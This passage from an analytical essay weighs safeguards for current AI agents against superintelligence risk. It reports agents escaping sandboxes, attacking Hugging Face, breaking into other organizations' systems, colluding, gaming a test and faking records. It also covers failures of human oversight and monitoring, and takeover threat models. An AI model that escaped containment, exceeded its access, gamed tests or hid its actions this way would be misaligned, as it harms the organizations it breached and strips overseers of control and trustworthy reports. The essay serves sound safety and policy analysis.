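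The transfer therefore counts against the strongest form of the neglect objection, since a company deeply concerned with superintelligence assigned many people to protecting its present systems. But the transfer was temporary, and most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer. It was also partly meant to keep the company's own models from being stolen. Anthropic acknowledges that it overlooked the tests run by outside partners, during which Claude broke into other organizations' systems.

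### Where attention should move

Even if concern about superintelligence does take some resources from work on agent risks, moving them back would be right only if they did more good there. That depends partly on people's skills. A researcher who studies how a future system might deceive its overseers may be poorly suited to improving calendar permissions, and a skilled security engineer may be wasted on theories of superintelligence. It also depends on how far the same safeguards serve both purposes, which people who raise this objection seldom consider.

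Resources diverted from superintelligence would not necessarily go to agent safety. O'Sullivan would presumably put them into protecting workers and people under surveillance, and Hattiangadi and colleagues into the climate. These may be better causes, but arguments for them don't support more work on agent safety. Anyone who wants more of that work has to compare it with these alternatives as well as with work on superintelligence.

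Some neglect could be fixed with little time or money. Staufer and colleagues suggest that voluntary reporting has failed and that governments may need to require it. If writing up existing practice took ten hours for each of the 135 missing safety entries, at $50 an hour, the total would be $67,500, or $2,250 per agent. Running tests that developers had never done would cost far more. But a company that has run tests and not published them can't convincingly blame the cost of disclosure or a lack of attention caused by concern about superintelligence.

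## Whether safeguards for today's agents help against superintelligence

People who argue over whether present agents or superintelligence deserve more attention usually assume that the two need different work. They would have less to argue about if the safeguards on an office agent also helped to control a far more capable system. Some people see near-term safeguards as groundwork for later ones, while others think they have little bearing on superintelligence. Still others think they could make matters worse by creating false confidence or helping companies release riskier systems. Nobody can test these views on a superintelligence, so the available evidence is how safeguards have fared as models improved and what each one needs to work.

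### Safeguards as groundwork

AI systems have so far improved step by step, and the companies that build much more capable agents will probably be ones that already run agents today. A company that loses track of its agents' credentials now is unlikely to do better when the agents are more capable. The incidents of 2026 exposed shared services that linked separate sandboxes, alarms that responders misjudged, and records that agents could alter. It was better to find these faults while the agents were only working toward a passing score.

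The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, addresses both concerns. Its main report sets priorities for research on loss of control. A companion report gives ten principles for managing agents in use, including least privilege, traceable identity, auditability and interruptibility, but it excludes agents that pursue misaligned goals. The Consensus also finds that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to adopt them. If so, a company that doesn't routinely use existing methods would gain little from better ones.

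However, practice with weak systems can be misleading. A shared package service can run for years without trouble if no model is able to exploit it, but that record doesn't show what would happen with a model that could. This groundwork is therefore more useful for the habits the organization develops than for the particular barriers it builds.

### The view that present methods will not hold

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the case against carry-over in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It runs roughly as follows:

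1. Developers grow a model through training instead of writing its behavior line by line, so they don't choose what it ends up wanting.
2. Training rewards good behavior in the situations it covers. A model may behave well there and pursue something else once it has more options.
3. A superintelligence with aims foreign to people's would have reason to take resources and to keep people from stopping it, and it would be able to do both.
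4. Developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to take over. The methods then have to work on the first system that is strong enough, because nobody would get a second try.

They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach for repairs after launch. They conclude that governments should halt the development of superintelligence everywhere.

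The fourth step is the most relevant to near-term safeguards. Suppose a company tests a sandbox 1,000 times and the agent never escapes. If real use resembles the tests, the company can be 95% confident that the true escape rate is below about 0.3%. But if a later model can find escape methods that the tested one could not, the tests provide no upper bound on its escape rate.

The argument is weaker if ability rises gradually. Developers would then see serious but survivable failures, and their last tests before the dangerous point would resemble the conditions after it. The attack on Hugging Face was a failure of this kind, and it led OpenAI to rebuild its isolation and monitoring. But such failures serve as warnings only if people learn about them, and Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) complain in *One Year Closer* that OpenAI was slow to disclose the attack and that August's findings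 were much worse than its first announcements implied.

Yudkowsky and Soares give a good reason not to treat a clean test record as proof of safety, but much less reason to think that present work contributes nothing. Even the halt they want would require inspectors who could find out what developers were training, and people are now learning how to arrange outside access to AI companies.

### What each safeguard relies on

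Much of this disagreement comes from treating "safeguards" as one thing. They fail under different conditions, so some should last longer than others.

| Safeguard | What it relies on | Prospects with much abler agents |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege, sandboxes, network limits | The agent not finding a flaw or talking someone into opening a way through | Better with fewer connections, but uncertain |
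| Fixed checks, such as a cap on payments | Correct rules, enforced by software the agent can't change | Fairly good for the one thing they check |
| Backups and reversible actions | Harm that people notice and can undo | Good for lost data, poor for a model that has copied itself elsewhere |
| Human approval, runtime guards, review of logs | An overseer who understands what an action will do | Poor once the agent is much abler than the overseer |
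| Training a model to refuse or to ask | The model's own inclinations | Unknown |
| Incident reporting, access rules, outside investigation | People who learn of a problem and act on it | Fairly good, if they act quickly enough |

The weakness is clearest in human approval. A beginner who had to approve a grandmaster's chess moves could check that each was legal, but not what it would lead to. Similarly, the calendar agent's user can read an email to Bob and see that it discloses no diagnosis. But if a much more capable agent wrote the email to influence Bob in a way the user couldn't foresee, reading it wouldn't help the user catch the problem.

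Other checks don't require the checker to be clever. A bank's software can refuse any payment above a limit, whoever asks, and a simple program can verify a mathematical proof that it could never have found. Such checks cover only what someone has defined exactly, and no one has defined "does no harm" that way.

Limits on access fall between these cases. If the calendar agent could see only when people were free or busy, a much more capable version might still infer from a regular weekly absence that someone was having medical treatment. The limit would still help, because such a guess would be less reliable than reading the calendar entry itself.

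Some overseers already depend on the systems they oversee. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack used GPT-5.6 Sol to help analyze the transcripts. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, reports that the same model accounted for roughly 5% of the activity in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis, but Platformer quotes them as saying that they could not rule out that it had lied and were not confident they would have detected it.

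Verma argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026) that companies moved quickly to contain agents after the summer, while their ability to detect a loss of control fell behind what the models can do. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), frontier models' reasoning is also becoming harder for people to oversee.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

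In October 2026, it became clearer how much companies rely on the limits of their models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had argued in August that catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was unlikely. Its first supporting claim was that the models probably lacked strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without being noticed. The report was less confident in Anthropic's safeguards against the worst case. It rated catastrophic harm from known misalignment as "likely to be mitigated", but harm from hidden misalignment that pervaded a model's behavior as only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated.

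In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) concluded that their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

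The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. They did not test the safeguards, so they conclude that nobody has shown the safeguards to be sufficient, not that the safeguards would fail.

Still, safety that depends on models' limited abilities disappears as they improve, even if no one removes a safeguard. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its report, that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale. METR reached a similar conclusion about a different danger, that AI might speed up AI research faster than people could manage. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed in November that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models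 had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### How far the July attack went toward a takeover

Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that the attack on Hugging Face, compared with the reward hacks known six months earlier, "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra presented this as a personal view.

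Cotra had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately to steal answers. The investigators instead found a large group that divided up its work, sacrificed members' chances of passing and tried to disguise its records. People who worry about AI takeover had long predicted that agents would cooperate against their operators and hide evidence, and the group showed early forms of both. Platformer quotes a longer version of the sentence, in which the agents would take over something smaller first. The most likely first step is a covert deployment inside an AI company, where copies of a model run without the staff's knowledge.

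One objection is that "50% of the way" has no defined scale. Suppose a takeover needed ten steps and the agents had managed six. If each of the other four had a 10% chance of success, the agents would complete all four once in 10,000 tries. The remaining steps could well be the hardest, since the agents would have to keep computers running while people tried to shut them down. But Cotra's comparison is about speed. If models had covered half the distance in six months and kept improving as fast as Cotra expects, a low chance of takeover by today's models would offer little reassurance about later ones.

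The agents' motives also count against the comparison. They were trying to pass a test, and Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The faked records the investigators saw were small trials and easy to notice. Cotra told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on the test, so the 1,200 on the message board were a small minority, though a small minority was enough to break into another company.

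Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, argues that calling agents rogue is an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures other important issues. This is a fair complaint about headlines, and it helps keep responsibility with the companies. But it doesn't settle how dangerous the agents' conduct was, and Moody also finds some of that conduct worrying, such as impersonating people. Cotra's figure is best read as one well-placed person's sense of how much changed in half a year, not a probability of takeover.

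### False confidence and easier deployment

A safeguard can make things worse if people respond to it by taking more risk. In the earlier example, a safeguard cut the harms done by a company's agents from ten a day to one. If the company then felt safe enough to run 20 times as many agents, it would have 20 harms a day, twice as many as before the safeguard. It would also get 20 times as much work done, which may be worth the extra harms if they are misplaced files, but would not be if any of them could be catastrophic.

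Safeguards also let a company sell models it would otherwise have to hold back. Anthropic's filters, for example, let it offer Fable to everyone, and the sales help pay for stronger models. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because falling behind is too damaging. Under that pressure, a company may use a new safety method to move faster rather than to reduce risk.

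Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has defended the opposite strategy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces Amodei's reply to the critic Nathan Calvin, who had pointed to the company's enormous spending on computing and its decision to drop unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei answered that a company can raise standards across the industry by building AI responsibly, and that this works far better from the frontier. He also listed measures that cost the company money, including strict filters on biology and a delay in releasing Mythos. These measures show that Anthropic has made sacrifices, but they can't show whether the industry is safer than it would be if Anthropic had stayed behind the frontier.

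The fear that safeguards will create false confidence is a poor reason to leave agents unprotected, because companies deployed agents widely before good safeguards existed. People gave a coding agent access to a live database without waiting for proof that it was safe. The fear of false confidence does justify stating exactly what a safeguard has been tested against. The METR review did this well by agreeing that the risk was low and explaining why that might not last.

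### Reporting and investigation as institutions

Incident reporting, access rules, and outside investigation rely on people, so they can keep working when the technology changes. Investigators who know how to obtain an AI company's records could use that knowledge to investigate a model unlike any today. But these arrangements are still new. Their main weaknesses are missing evidence, dependence on the companies, and slowness.

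The investigators of the Hugging Face attack received about 1,300 transcripts and took no payment from OpenAI, but their agreement with the company excluded the questions of whether its safeguards worked and how far the break-in had spread. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. That concern is legitimate and will grow, because the most dangerous research may also be the most valuable to rivals.

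METR's access to Anthropic has improved since its first, lightweight review. Anthropic gave six METR staff access like an employee's and gave up the right to veto their reports (*An update on independent evaluators*, October 2026). Gyges (2026) had already dismissed the idea of METR as a check in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Amodei had compared the arrangement to bank supervision, but a bank can't dismiss its regulator. Gyges's objection is sound as long as the arrangement stays voluntary, though a law could remove much of its force.

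Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that good scores may only show that training taught the model to pass the tests. Talk of "auditing" safety is therefore premature, because auditors need a standard to check against. Cotra still considers the auditor's role valuable, and publishing the evidence would let outsiders help develop such a standard.

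Speed may matter most. The main attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days, and New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours to report a critical incident. If a future system did the same damage in an hour, a report on the third day would help investigators but come too late to help stop the attack.

### Capable systems that are not agents

Another approach is to avoid building superintelligent agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would form theories to account for the data, and another would use them to answer questions. Both would express uncertainty as probabilities instead of committing to a single explanation.

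Such a system could help with research and also guard ordinary agents. Before the calendar agent sent an email, the Scientist AI would estimate how likely the email was to cause harm, and software would block the email if the estimate exceeded a set limit. The Scientist AI could be as capable as the agent it checked, which human reviewers may not be.

However, a loop and some tools can turn a question-answering model into an agent. Someone could ask the system which action would best achieve a goal, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. Companies would have a strong incentive to do this because customers pay for finished work. Training might also produce goals that nobody intended. The proposal therefore needs access rules as much as any agent does, and it is still a research program.

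### Proposals to pace or cap frontier AI

Near-term safeguards limit what an agent can do once a company runs it. Several proposals from 2026 would instead limit how quickly companies build stronger models or how strong those models may become.

In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. No single company can provide this coordination, and one that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, Anthropic wants the industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate pacing as soon as possible, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is stopping.

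Amodei proposed a more specific rule in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). A company that has trained a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei would also require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and would let the government block risky training, but he opposes a general pause. The wait covers internal use, which rules on product releases miss. A wait that long could be substantial, since Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only about 75 days after Opus 4.5. Its value depends on how people use the time, because 90 days of testing with methods that can't detect misalignment would mostly just delay development.

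According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that they be required to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. This would reverse the usual burden of proof, because progress would stop unless someone produced the evidence.

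Their suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. More reinforcement learning would be particularly unfortunate because that is where models learn reward hacking. Perplexity also doesn't measure what an agent can access.

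### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term refers to an industry shaping regulation to suit itself, often by making it too expensive for others to compete.

One reason for suspicion is that if every company had to wait 90 days after each large advance, a rival three months behind would stay three months behind. Mowshowitz also discusses a bill that Anthropic drafted and shared with Congress. It would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the bill's wording on state law.

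But a waiting period applies only to companies that train much stronger models, so it would not burden small developers. More than a thousand employees had asked for pacing before Amodei's plan appeared. Self-interest is a reason to read each clause closely. Evaluators with legal authority would restrain the leading companies, while a federal law that replaced state rules with weaker ones would benefit them.

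### Where the two concerns compete

Work on today's agents competes with work on superintelligence most clearly for specialists. METR's staff can't examine an office agent while they are inside Anthropic studying whether AI is speeding up research. Few people have the skills or the access for either job, so more money would not fix the shortage quickly. By contrast, when Anthropic moved researchers and product engineers to security work in 2026, it took time mainly from new features and models, not from research into superintelligence.

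Money is easier to share when it pays for work that addresses both concerns. OpenAI's new monitoring, for example, can catch an agent that misuses a password as well as one that tries to escape. Research on how a superintelligence might reason, or on the right limit for perplexity, doesn't help a customer whose agent deletes a database, and the better backup that would help that customer wouldn't restrain a superintelligence.

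The two concerns can conflict in legislation even when lawmakers have time for both. A federal law on catastrophic risk that overrode state law could remove protections against ordinary harm, such as California's rule that defendants can't escape liability by arguing that an AI acted autonomously. Lawmakers could avoid this by overriding only state rules on the same catastrophic risks, or by not overriding state law at all.

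Other bills could serve both purposes. *AI #179 Part 2* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu (D) and Nathaniel Moran (R). Lieu presented it as a response to models that escape their guardrails, as OpenAI's did, or that have too few. A tested way to halt an agent would help with a runaway payment process this year. It would also be useful if a far more capable system misbehaved later, provided that people noticed in time and the system couldn't interfere with the switch.

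Logs that agents can't alter, credentials that expire, and a duty to notify victims of an incident would all be worth adopting for present agents alone, so organizations don't need to agree about superintelligence before adopting them. But the main benefits of pacing rules and capability limits depend on how dangerous future models turn out to be, so supporters of these measures also have to defend a forecast of that danger.
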